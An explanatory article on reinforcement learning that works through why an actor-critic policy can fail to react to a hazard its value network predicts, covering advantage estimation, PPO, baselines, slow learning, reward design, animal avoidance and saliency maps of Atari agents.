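# Why a reinforcement-learning policy can ignore a hazard that its value network detects

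## How an actor-critic agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Many agents have two learned parts. The policy network, or actor, turns an observation into probabilities over the available actions. The value network, or critic, predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. Game-playing programs, simulated robots and some language models that carry out long tasks use this actor-critic design.

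When a danger appears, the value network's prediction may drop sharply while the policy network keeps producing the same actions. This looks like an agent that notices a threat and does nothing about it. Whether that description is accurate depends on how each network is trained, most of which can be explained with a few short formulas.

### An agent in a corridor

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor towards an exit that gives a positive reward. In some episodes, a saw slides towards the agent from the far end. Hitting the saw gives a negative reward and ends the episode. The saw is a hazard, which here means anything in the environment that lowers future reward if the agent meets it. The agent can keep walking, or it can take an evasive action by stepping into an alcove, where it loses a little time waiting for the saw to pass.

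The observation is the input the agent receives at one time step, here a camera image, and it may omit part of the corridor's true state. For example, a single image shows where the saw is but not which way it is moving. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) describes the two usual remedies, which are to feed the network the last few images together ("frame stacking") or to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

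The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A collision ten steps away therefore weighs less than a collision on the next step.

### Value, action value and advantage

Three quantities describe how good things are for the agent. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its current policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The advantage is the difference:

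A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the advantages in any state average to zero under that policy. A positive advantage means the action has a higher value than the policy's average in that state.

V depends on the agent's policy. If the agent always walks on, it will hit the saw, so V falls steeply when the saw comes into view. V hardly changes if the agent nearly always steps aside, because it then loses only the time it spends waiting. A large fall in V therefore predicts a bad outcome under the current policy, and a better policy might lose little reward in the same corridor.

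V also doesn't identify the best action. An agent that knows the optimal action values, Q, can simply choose the action with the largest value, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) singles out as the special feature of Q. Murphy's equations show that an agent with only V also needs a model of the rewards and of where each action leads. A PPO agent, the kind used in several of the later cases, learns no such model.

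Murphy illustrates the gap with a small example. An agent moves up or down a line of cells and receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell. With γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle cell both have an optimal action value of 1, because an agent that moves up can still turn round and collect the reward later. The state's value is also 1, so both advantages are zero and an exact value prediction gives no guidance on which way to move. With γ = 0.9, the detour reduces the discounted return, so the two action values differ.

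### The prediction error and GAE

The agent never observes V, Q or A directly. It has to estimate them from experience, and the basic ingredient is the one-step prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Here s' is the state that follows s. The error δ is the reward received plus the value network's discounted prediction for s', minus its prediction for s. A positive δ means the step went better than predicted. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that if V is exact, the average of δ equals the true advantage of the action taken.

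When the saw comes into view in the corridor, V(s') is far below V(s), so δ is strongly negative. This error applies to the action the agent took just before the saw appeared. If the saw appears at random regardless of what the agent does, small positive errors from steps when no saw appears cancel these negative errors over many episodes. Once the saw is in view, V(s) is already low, so if the value network has fully predicted a collision, the collision produces an error near zero.

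A single δ depends heavily on the value network being right. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and Moritz's paper introduced, adds up the errors from the present step onwards with shrinking weights:

Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

so that the error k steps ahead has weight (γλ)^k. The hat marks an estimate. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the sum reaches. At λ = 0 only the first error remains, which gives a steady estimate but a biased one wherever V is wrong. At λ = 1 the predictions in the middle cancel and the sum becomes the return actually received minus V(s). That estimate introduces no bias however bad V is, but it is noisy, since it carries all the luck of the rest of the episode. In the paper's simulated walking tasks, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

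Errors more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead have little weight. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses defaults of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 in a sample implementation, which give a horizon of about 17 steps. An error 40 steps after the decision that caused it would have a weight of roughly 9 per cent in the sum. This is why a value network that responds early to hazards is useful. The fall in V registers the loss at the step where the collision became likely, well before it happens.

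### One PPO update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), combines these pieces. The review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still counts it among the most used algorithms in the field.

Each update begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. At each step, the program records the observation, action and reward, the probability that the policy gave to the action, and the value network's prediction. From these records it computes the errors δ, the advantage estimates Â, and a target for the value network at each step, R̂ = Â + V(s), where V(s) is the recorded prediction. The recorded and computed numbers stay fixed for the rest of the update.

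The program trains the value network by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to shrink the squared difference between V(s) and R̂. If episodes with a saw in view keep ending in collisions, the network's prediction for such images falls. The loss does not compare actions, so the prediction will become accurate whether or not an alcove was within reach.

The policy network trains on the advantages. For each recorded step, let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO raises the average of

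min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits and ε is typically 0.2. In words, an action with a positive advantage becomes more probable and an action with a negative advantage less so, but the objective offers no further gain once ρ has moved about 20 per cent in the favourable direction. Clipping matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO's designers measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes. Many implementations add a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which encourages exploration.

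This formula includes only actions that the agent took. If the agent never stepped aside with the saw in view, the batch contains no data on what stepping aside would have led to.

During training, the value prediction serves as a baseline that is subtracted from the return, and the policy learns from the difference, called the advantage (Â). The reason, according to the 2026 review, is that ten points is an excellent result in a state that usually yields zero or one, but a very poor one in a state that usually yields a hundred. Bista calls the critic a "learned measuring instrument" and warns against the common programming mistake of letting the policy's training signal flow back into the value network through the advantage. To prevent this, the policy update should treat Â as a constant.

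*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats the critic's job as a tracking problem, because each change to the policy changes the correct values. Any error that remains in the critic can bias the next policy update.

A value network can also cause the opposite problem by fitting its data too well too soon. The GAE paper therefore updates the policy using the value function from before it is fitted to the new batch. If the value network were first fitted to the batch until every δ was zero, the policy would get no gradient. Large current systems take the same precaution. *T1* (2026) trains a language-model agent with 122 billion parameters to work in a computer terminal, and uses a second full-size copy of the model as the critic. The critic trains first at each step, but the advantages are computed from its predictions before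 that training.

### How the value network can affect behaviour

A PPO agent picks each action by sampling from the policy network's probabilities, without using the value prediction. Wilhelm and Ventura (2025) write in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* that the critic "performs no function at evaluation time". In Bista's sample code, one function computes both the action probabilities and the value, samples the action from the probabilities, and returns the value for later use in training. Deleting the value output from a trained agent would therefore not change its behavior.

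Some other agents use value predictions to choose actions. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest predicted action value, and some planning agents use value predictions to compare possible futures. The review also describes GRPO, a method for training language models that has no critic. The puzzle of why a policy doesn't react when the predicted value falls applies to agents that have a value network but don't use it to choose actions.

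In actor-critic agents, the value network can influence behaviour through the baseline and through the encoder, the layers that turn raw input into features. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compare the two encoder arrangements in use in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a shared encoder supplies the same features to two small output stages, a policy head and a value head. In the other, the policy and value networks each use a separate encoder to learn their own features from the observation.

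*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the policy and value networks usually share an encoder when the input is an image. Features learned for one task can then help the other, though the two training signals may change the encoder in conflicting ways. In the corridor, the value loss could train a shared encoder to represent saws, and the policy head would then receive a saw feature as input. The policy head might still give that feature almost no weight, because only the advantages train it to use the feature.

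Separate encoders remove even that connection. *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026), an application to particle physics, explains that the value loss then adds nothing directly to the policy's gradient. The critic affects the policy only through the baseline, but Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic still biases which experiences the agent collects in training. A later section covers what the two encoders learn.

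### Four questions inside "the agent sees the threat"

People who watch such an agent tend to say that it sees the threat, which combines four separate questions, each with its own test.

A hazard may be in the critic's input but not the actor's, because designers sometimes give the critic extra information during training. *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends learning paths to students, gives its critic a simulator's running estimate of what the student has mastered. Its actor receives only the estimate from the start, since a real tutoring system could not observe the later estimates. In a corridor designed this way, the value network might get the saw's position from the simulator while the saw was still out of the camera's view. V would fall, but the policy network would have no information about the saw.

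The policy network's encoder may discard information about the saw even when the saw is in plain view. A probe, a small model trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations, can test whether the policy network's features encode the saw. If the policy and value networks have separate encoders, the activations have to come from the policy network, because a saw feature in the value network doesn't show that the policy network has one. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that later layers use it.

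A counterfactual test is the natural way to check whether the value prediction responds to a saw. The test runs the value network on two observations that differ only in the saw and compares the outputs. A small difference alone is ambiguous, because the network may fail to detect saws, or the policy may avoid them so well that they barely reduce the expected reward.

Giving the policy network the same pair of observations shows whether the action probabilities change. The probabilities are a better guide than the action taken, because a rise in the chance of stepping aside from 1 to 10 per cent would leave most episodes looking the same. An unchanged policy does not prove a fault. If the saw fills the corridor and no alcove is within reach, every action has the same low action value and every advantage is zero, so even a perfectly trained agent could show a steep fall in V and no change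 in its behaviour. But if the agent could avoid the collision by stepping into an open alcove, a fall in V with no change in the policy means that the agent is giving up reward it could have had.

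## A worked example: an agent that predicts a collision and does not step aside

Suppose the saw in the corridor is already close and an open alcove is within reach. The agent has one decision left. It can stay on its path and crash, for a return of −1, or dodge into the alcove, for a return of 0. The policy dodges with probability p. These numbers determine what the two networks can learn here, so we can work out the training signal by hand.

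### The gradient on the dodge logit

The value is the average return under the policy:

V = p·0 + (1−p)·(−1) = −(1−p)

Subtracting it from each return gives the advantages:

A(dodge) = 0 − V = 1−p

A(stay) = −1 − V = −p

If the agent dodges once in a hundred times, V is −0.99 and the advantage of dodging is 0.99, close to its maximum.

The policy network does not output p directly. It outputs a logit, a number θ that the softmax function converts into a probability. With two actions, and the logit for staying held at zero, p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)). The policy gradient averages, over the recorded actions, the advantage multiplied by the slope of the action's log-probability with respect to θ. That slope is 1−p for a dodge and −p for a crash. A dodge therefore contributes (1−p)² and happens with probability p, while a crash contributes p² and happens with probability 1−p. The expected gradient is

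p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01. The advantage of dodging roughly doubles between those two policies, from 0.5 to 0.99, but the gradient becomes about 25 times smaller because the agent so rarely dodges.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that the gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. In a problem with many states, this is also multiplied by the fraction of time the agent spends in the state. If the saw is in view on one step in fifty, the average gradient per step at p = 0.01 is about 0.0002.

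### What the baseline changes

The calculation above used V as the baseline. Any other number b, subtracted from both returns, gives the same expected gradient, because its total contribution is

−b·[ p(1−p) + (1−p)(−p) ] = 0

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for any number of actions. The probabilities add up to one, so their slopes add up to zero, and adding the same constant to every action's value does not change the expected policy gradient.

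The baseline does change which samples carry the gradient. At p = 0.01, the contributions are:

| Baseline | One crash | One dodge | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| −0.99 (accurate V) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| −0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| −1.5 (too pessimistic) | −0.005 | 1.485 | 0.0099 |

Without a baseline, the whole gradient comes from crashes. Using an accurate value prediction as the baseline cuts each crash's contribution to a hundredth of what it was, and 99 per cent of the expected gradient then comes from dodges. But a batch of 100 such decisions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no dodges, in which case the average gradient is 0.0001 and the policy hardly changes.

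The order of events in training therefore matters. While the value network still predicts about 0 with the saw in view, every crash produces a large negative error and pushes the policy towards dodging. Once the network predicts the crash correctly, the error on a crash shrinks to −0.01. From then on, the policy has to learn from dodges, which it almost never makes. An accurate value network can therefore coexist with a policy that does not dodge, even when the code has no bugs and the policy network has full information about the saw.

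Baselines are usually used to make the gradient estimate less noisy. The value function is not always the best choice for this, although *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls it the baseline that minimizes the noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) study a bandit, a problem with a single repeated decision, in which the good action has a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0. Lowering both rewards by 1 gives the corridor example, and their least noisy baseline becomes −p, which equals V only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, this baseline gives the third row of the table, where every sample contributes the same amount. With the accurate value prediction as the baseline, single-sample gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.1, roughly a hundred times the figure for no baseline.

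Chung and colleagues argue that the direction of each update matters more than its noise. An accurate V always lies between the two returns, so crashes and dodges both push the policy towards dodging. If the baseline is below −1, as in the last row of the table, even a crash looks better than expected, so a batch with no dodges makes the agent less likely to dodge. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour "committal" because the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did.

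They tested this on their bandit with a baseline equivalent to −2 in the corridor. They did 100 runs at each of three learning rates, and from the lowest rate to the highest, 5, 14 and 22 runs settled on the bad action. These runs used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action taken and so makes much larger changes when probabilities are near 0 or 1. In a grid of four rooms with three goals, the agent with the lowest baseline settled on a policy that reached no goal in the time allowed.

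A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that the natural policy gradient does reach the best action if the baseline is the true value. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing the noise, which is unbounded with or without it. In the corridor, a value network that overestimates the harm is therefore more dangerous to learning than one that predicts it exactly.

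Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a baseline no longer leaves the expected gradient unchanged once an algorithm clips or truncates the ratio between the new and old probabilities, as PPO does. They study language-model training, but the same effect appears in the corridor. With PPO's usual limit of 20 per cent, a recorded dodge stops contributing to the gradient once p, the probability of dodging, has risen from 0.01 to 0.012. A recorded crash with a negative advantage keeps contributing until the probability of staying has fallen from 0.99 to about 0.79, which puts p near 0.21. An accurate baseline shifts the gradient from crashes to dodges, which are the samples that PPO cuts off soonest.

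### Slow learning and permanent failure

An agent can still learn when the gradient is small. *Small steps no more* (2025) derives the same expected update for two actions, p(1−p) times the learning rate times the difference in reward, and proves that the policy converges to the better action with probability one at any constant learning rate. However, the proof assumes a single state, a separate logit for each action and unlimited time. An earlier analysis, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), shows that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates, but the constant of proportionality can be very large after a bad start.

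In the corridor, following the exact gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, the policy takes about 1,080 updates to go from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and about 10,100 if it starts from p = 0.001. The time is roughly proportional to 1/p, so training could easily end before a policy that has almost stopped dodging learns to dodge again.

With a third action, training can at first make the agent less likely to dodge, even with a perfect critic and no sampling noise. Suppose the agent can also speed up, which returns −3, and that it dodges, stays and speeds up with probabilities 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. V is then −1.09, so staying has a positive advantage of 0.09 only because speeding up is worse. Probability times advantage gives 0.085 for the logit of staying and 0.011 for the logit of dodging, so training initially raises the logit of staying faster.

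Mei and colleagues show the same effect with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, exact gradient updates came close to the best policy within 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the algorithm spent more than 7,000 steps near a worse action. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to the poor actions that pull down the average. Their method gives less weight to updates from rare, bad actions and escapes much sooner from the same start. Their guarantee covers policies with a separate logit for every state and action. They also construct a case where the method fails because states share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

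Learning can be even slower in problems with many states. The review *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed examples in which the softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or longer, and attributes the delay to the best actions having probabilities close to zero.

An agent can reach such a start naturally. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) uses the term saturation for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on poor actions, and lists changes in the environment, pretraining on another task and unlucky updates as causes. An agent that first trained in corridors without saws would have learned to walk on almost every time. When saws arrive, its value network can lower its prediction within a few batches because it only needs to observe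 crashes, but the policy needs examples of dodging, which the agent rarely tries.

Garg and colleagues change the gradient estimator so that each sample adjusts only the logit of the action taken. In the corridor with an accurate critic at p = 0.01, a crash would then lower the logit for staying by 0.01 times the learning rate, compared with 0.0001 times the learning rate under the standard estimator. The expected update is the same, but the larger random movements can carry the policy away from the extreme. A more common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out action probabilities. Mei and colleagues prove that it makes convergence much faster but slightly changes the final policy.

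None of these experiments contains a hazard. They support the example's algebra and make slow learning a plausible cause of the behaviour, but they don't show that it is the cause in any particular game-playing agent.

### A crash that no action can prevent

If the alcove is closed, both actions return −1. As in the previous section, every advantage is then zero no matter how far V falls, so the gradient is zero for every p.

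In general, if dodging is better than staying by an amount Δ, the expected gradient is Δ·p(1−p). The gradient therefore depends on the difference between the outcomes, and it can stay small even when both are bad enough to make V fall sharply. If a saw gives a reward of −100 when the agent stays and −99 when it dodges, V falls to nearly −100, but the expected gradient is no larger than it was for the original saw.

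In this case, the baseline does reduce noise. With the accurate value, every sample contributes zero. Without a baseline, at p = 0.5, a crash after staying contributes 0.5 and a crash after dodging contributes −0.5, and these cancel only on average. The agent may even dodge toward the wall where the alcove is closed, because its behavior there comes from other sources, such as its starting weights, the entropy bonus or habits learned in similar-looking corridors.

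### Harm that arrives late

A crash may be unavoidable now because of a decision the agent made earlier. Suppose the last open alcove is 20 steps before the point of collision, and nothing the agent does after passing it can prevent the crash. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, generalized advantage estimation gives a prediction error that comes 20 steps after an action a weight of about 0.35 in that action's advantage estimate. At 40 steps, the weight is about 0.12.

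If the value network fails to predict the collision and outputs 0 throughout, the only error is the −1 at the collision. The decision to walk past the alcove then gets an advantage estimate of −0.35, although it actually lowers the discounted return by 0.98. The actions just before the collision get estimates close to −1, although none of them caused it. With 40 steps between the alcove and the saw, the estimate for the decision is only −0.12.

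A critic that predicts the crash early changes which step is penalized. Suppose V drops to about −0.98 on the first step after the alcove. The drop produces an error with full weight when the agent walks past, and all later errors, including the one at the collision, are close to zero. At p = 0.5, V beside the alcove is −0.49, so the error is −0.49 for walking past and +0.49 for stepping in, which are the correct advantages.

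At p = 0.01, V beside the alcove is −0.97 because it already includes the expected penalty for walking past. Walking past therefore has an error of only −0.01. The critic puts the penalty in the right place, but subtracting the baseline removes most of it, as in the one-step example.

The action just before the prediction fell always gets the full penalty, even if a different action caused the harm. Suppose the network detects the saw only when it is large in the image, 15 steps after the alcove. The action at that step then gets the full penalty, the decision at the alcove gets about 46 per cent of it, and the actions after the drop get almost none. A sharp fall in V therefore shows when the network began to predict a low return, which may be well after the agent's last chance to act.

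### Damage without a penalty

In many games, the reward function contains no penalty for getting hurt. If the crash only ends the episode and an exit beyond the saw gives a reward of 1, then dodging returns 1 and staying returns 0, ignoring the discount for the walk to the exit. V becomes p, but both advantages and the expected gradient, p(1−p), are the same as before, so losing the later reward trains the policy as well as a penalty of the same size.

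Without a baseline, a crash contributes nothing to the gradient because its return is zero, and a batch with no dodges gives no gradient at all. The crashes in the first row of the earlier table were useful because of where zero fell on the reward scale. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies this problem in environments where reward drops suddenly to zero past a threshold. A positive baseline gives zero-return samples a negative weight, so they contribute to the update again. In the paper's tests of the basic policy-gradient algorithm at a low learning rate, adding a baseline markedly reduced sudden losses of reward. At ten times that rate, some runs failed even with a baseline.

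The signal is much weaker if the agent survives the collision. Suppose a collision only delays the agent's arrival at the exit by ten steps. With γ = 0.999, the delay lowers the return by about 0.01, and the gradient at p = 0.5 drops from 0.25 to 0.0025. If waiting in the alcove also takes ten steps, the two actions are equally good. If the damage has no effect on later reward, the gradient is zero however many collisions the agent experiences.

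The value network learns from the same reward, so collisions that don't reduce reward do not by themselves lower its prediction. The prediction may still fall if saws tend to appear in levels where reward is scarce for some other reason, such as a longer route to the exit. That correlation is real, but dodging the saw would not increase the reward. If the designer cares about the damage itself, the objective has to include it, for example as a separate penalty weighted by a multiplier.

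### When going on is the right choice

An agent can also have good reason to ignore a hazard. Suppose walking on earns 5 when the corridor is clear. When the saw is present, it still earns 5 but carries a 10 per cent risk of losing 20, so its expected return is 5 − 0.1·20 = 3. The only alternative is a detour worth 0, so walking on is still the better choice.

If the agent always walks on, V falls from 5 to 3 when the saw appears, and the advantage of the detour is −3. If the agent takes the detour with probability q, the expected gradient on the detour's logit is −3q(1−q). Training therefore makes the detour rarer, which is correct under this reward function.

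Walking on remains the better choice until the risk reaches 25 per cent, where its expected return is 0, the same as for turning back. As the risk rises to that point, V falls steadily from 5 to 0 while the best action stays the same. At 30 per cent, walking on is worth −1 and the agent should turn back. A well-trained agent's value prediction would therefore change smoothly, but its behaviour would change suddenly, and someone who tested it only at low risks would see no change in behaviour.

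The fall from 5 to 3 doesn't show that the agent is right to walk on, either. If the detour were worth 4, V would still be 3 for an agent that always walked on, and that agent would be giving up 1 each time. The two cases differ only in the action value of the detour, which the value network doesn't predict. The section on finding the cause in a trained agent describes tests that tell them apart.

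The reward function may not reflect the interests of the robot's owner. An owner who has to repair the robot may think a 10 per cent chance of a crash is far too high. In that case, the figure of 20 is wrong, and better training of either network would not correct it.

### Conditioned avoidance in animals

Psychologists encountered a related problem long before actor-critic programs existed. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes an early experiment in which a bell rang two seconds before a mild shock to a person's hand. The person could prevent the shock by moving a finger, which broke the electrical circuit. *Safety out of control* outlines a typical later version, in which a rat hears a tone and can avoid a shock by moving to another place or pressing a lever.

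Animals learn to do this, but early theorists were puzzled about how the absence of a shock could strengthen the response that prevented it, since most of the time no shock occurs anyway. The review *Avoidance learning* explains that psychologists first treated avoidance as a conditioned reflex, like a dog salivating at the sound of a metronome. That account fits poorly, because the experimenter chooses the response more or less arbitrarily and the response cancels the shock.

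Mowrer's mid-twentieth-century two-factor theory splits avoidance learning into two stages. The animal first learns to fear the warning signal because a shock follows it. In the second stage, as described in *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, any action that removes the signal is reinforced because it reduces the fear. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, these ideas still guide work on avoidance.

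In 2010, the psychologist Tiago Maia proposed an actor-critic account of conditioned avoidance, in which learned fear of the warning signal trains the escape response. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* applies the same kind of model to rats, and notes that a change in predicted punishment can drive learning even when no actual reward or punishment arrives.

The tone corresponds to the sight of the saw in the corridor, so with the corridor's numbers the critic learns V = −(1−p) while the tone sounds. If the animal makes the response, the tone stops and the prediction returns to 0. The prediction error is 0 − V = 1−p, which equals A(dodge). For an animal that almost never responds, this error is close to 1, so a single successful response is strongly reinforced even though it brings neither a reward nor a shock.

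The critic's prediction of the shock can train the avoidance response only after the animal has tried that response. A rat that froze at every tone would learn to predict the shock perfectly but not to avoid it, because its critic would never register the rise in value that follows an escape. Once the response is reliable, the formulas predict that the animal will keep avoiding the shock even though the tone barely changes the critic's value estimate, because V returns to 0 and the advantage of responding disappears as p approaches 1.

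## Saliency maps of game-playing agents, and the experiments that tested them

The corridor example came with exact action values. These aren't available for an agent that plays a video game from the screen image, so researchers often start with a saliency map, a picture of which parts of the image most affect a chosen output of the network. An actor-critic agent has two kinds of output, policy and value, so it has two kinds of map. A saw may be bright on the value map and dark on the policy map. How strongly this supports the claim that the critic detects the hazard and the actor ignores it depends on how the program computes the maps.

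### Gradient saliency

A gradient map measures how fast an output changes as each pixel changes. The program runs the network on an image x and picks one number from the output. It then uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight updates in training, to find the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel. The size of the derivative sets the pixel's brightness:

value map: |∂V(x)/∂xᵢ|

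policy map: |∂ log π(a|x)/∂xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is one pixel and π(a|x) is the probability of action a. The two maps can differ even when the policy and value heads share an encoder, because each head applies its own weights to the shared features.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a bright patch on the value map may raise or lower the prediction. A bright saw therefore does not by itself show that the saw lowers V.

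The policy map also depends on which action the program picks. In the worked example, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the dodge logit is 1−p for dodging and −p for staying. At p = 0.01, the map for staying is 99 times fainter than the map for dodging, even though the logit responds to the saw in the same way in both. Rescaling each map to its own brightest pixels removes this difference but also hides how weakly the policy responds to the image as a whole.

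A derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose V falls to its lowest level when the saw is half as distinct as it is now, and stays there as the saw becomes clearer. Slightly altering the saw's pixels then doesn't change V, so the map is dark there, even though erasing the saw would raise V a great deal. Integrated gradients, which the CoinRun section explains, are one way to address this.

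### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, which produce images unlike anything in the game. They blur a small patch of the image instead and measure how far the outputs move. For each location, the program mixes a blurred copy of the frame I into the original through a soft-edged mask M, which is strongest at that location:

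I′ = I·(1 − M) + blur(I)·M

It runs the network on both frames and computes two scores:

S_π = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The program repeats the blurring and scoring at every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the frame. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, spreads out its pixels and gives the policy less precise information about the ball's position.

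Greydanus and colleagues compare logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did. As a result, S_π can be large even when the agent's behaviour barely changes. Suppose blurring the saw lowers the corridor agent's dodge logit from −2.2 to −4.6, so that the chance of dodging falls from 10 to 1 per cent. S_π is then about 2.9, a strong response, but the agent walks on at least 90 per cent of the time with or without the blur. If the network has a separate logit for each action and the blur adds 2 to both, S_π is 4 and the probabilities don't change at all.

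The two scores also have different scales. Doubling every reward in the game doubles V and so quadruples S_V, while S_π does not depend on the units of reward. A saw's brightness is therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of the same map, and not as an absolute comparison between the value map and the policy map.

The blur applies only to the current frame, but these agents also had a recurrent memory of earlier frames. In Pong, as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's paddle and showed almost nothing on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball's fully predictable path. A hazard that is dark on the map may therefore be one whose position the network can infer from earlier frames.

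### Actor and critic maps in Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to agents that played games for the Atari 2600, a home console whose games serve as a standard benchmark. The agents used A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm. A single network produced both the action logits and the value, with separate units for each only in the last layer. Agents for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders scored well above human baselines.

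The two maps often differed in these strong agents. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien the agent was about to shoot, and the critic's map highlighted it later, shortly before the reward. In Breakout, where the player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball, the fully trained critic's map highlighted the corner where a tunnel through the bricks helps the agent score, while the actor's map highlighted the ball and paddle. A mismatch alone is therefore not a sign of a fault.

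In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) split a Q-learning network into one stream that estimates V and another that estimates the advantages, and computed a gradient map for each. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map stayed mostly dark until a car was directly in front. Wang and colleagues explain that steering makes practically no difference while the road ahead is clear. A distant car is a hazard that can lower the expected reward long before the agent needs to take any particular action, so the policy is right not to react yet.

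The split matters for Q-learning agents because each of their ordinary outputs reflects the value of the state as well as the value of the action, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Blurring an enemy might raise every action value by the same amount, which would make the enemy bright on the map without changing the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on four games, checking whether the maps depend on the learned weights and whether they are faithful to the agent's reasoning. The most faithful method depended on the situation.

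Greydanus and colleagues checked their method against a known answer by adding a cue to the game, a row of pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong expert agent would most probably choose. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Both groups reached human-level scores and played in ways that looked the same, but in all three games the saliency maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the cue from the controls.

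They then showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 15 students picked the agent that relied on the cue and 11 picked the control. With maps, 8 picked the agent that relied on the cue and 18 picked the control. Every student watched the videos without maps first, so some of the change may come from a second viewing. The cue was also easy to find because it sat apart from everything else on the screen. Saliency maps are harder to interpret for enemies in a game, which move and overlap with other things that matter.

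### Enemies in games the agents played badly

The A3C agents never beat the human baselines in Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, so Greydanus and colleagues used the policy maps to investigate why. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The maps of several partly trained agents were bright on corridors the agent had already cleared and dark on both the ghosts and Pac-Man, and these agents did not avoid the ghosts. In Enduro, the policy map was bright on distant mountains and dark on a car that the agent needed to avoid.

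These agents ignore hazards, but the published images for these games omit the critic's saliency maps, so they can't show whether the value prediction responded to the ghost or the car. If it did not, both outputs missed the hazard, not just the policy.

Greydanus and colleagues found a likely cause, which is that the Ms. Pac-Man agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it. As the worked example showed, an agent can still learn to avoid harm without a penalty if the harm reduces its later reward enough. But Ms. Pac-Man continues after a capture until the lives run out, and the discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away. Much of a capture's effect on reward may be just a delay. Retraining the agent with a penalty for capture would test this explanation.

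*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compares an agent's saliency maps with where human players look in the frames just before the agent loses a life. In Frostbite, the agent's map highlighted the entrance to an igloo, while humans looked at the player's character, which an enemy was approaching from the left. The paper classes this as a failure to attend to the right object. In Ms. Pac-Man, both the agent's map and the human gaze centered on the Pac-Man that a ghost was about to catch, but the agent did not run away. In Seaquest, a submarine game, both centered on the empty oxygen bar.

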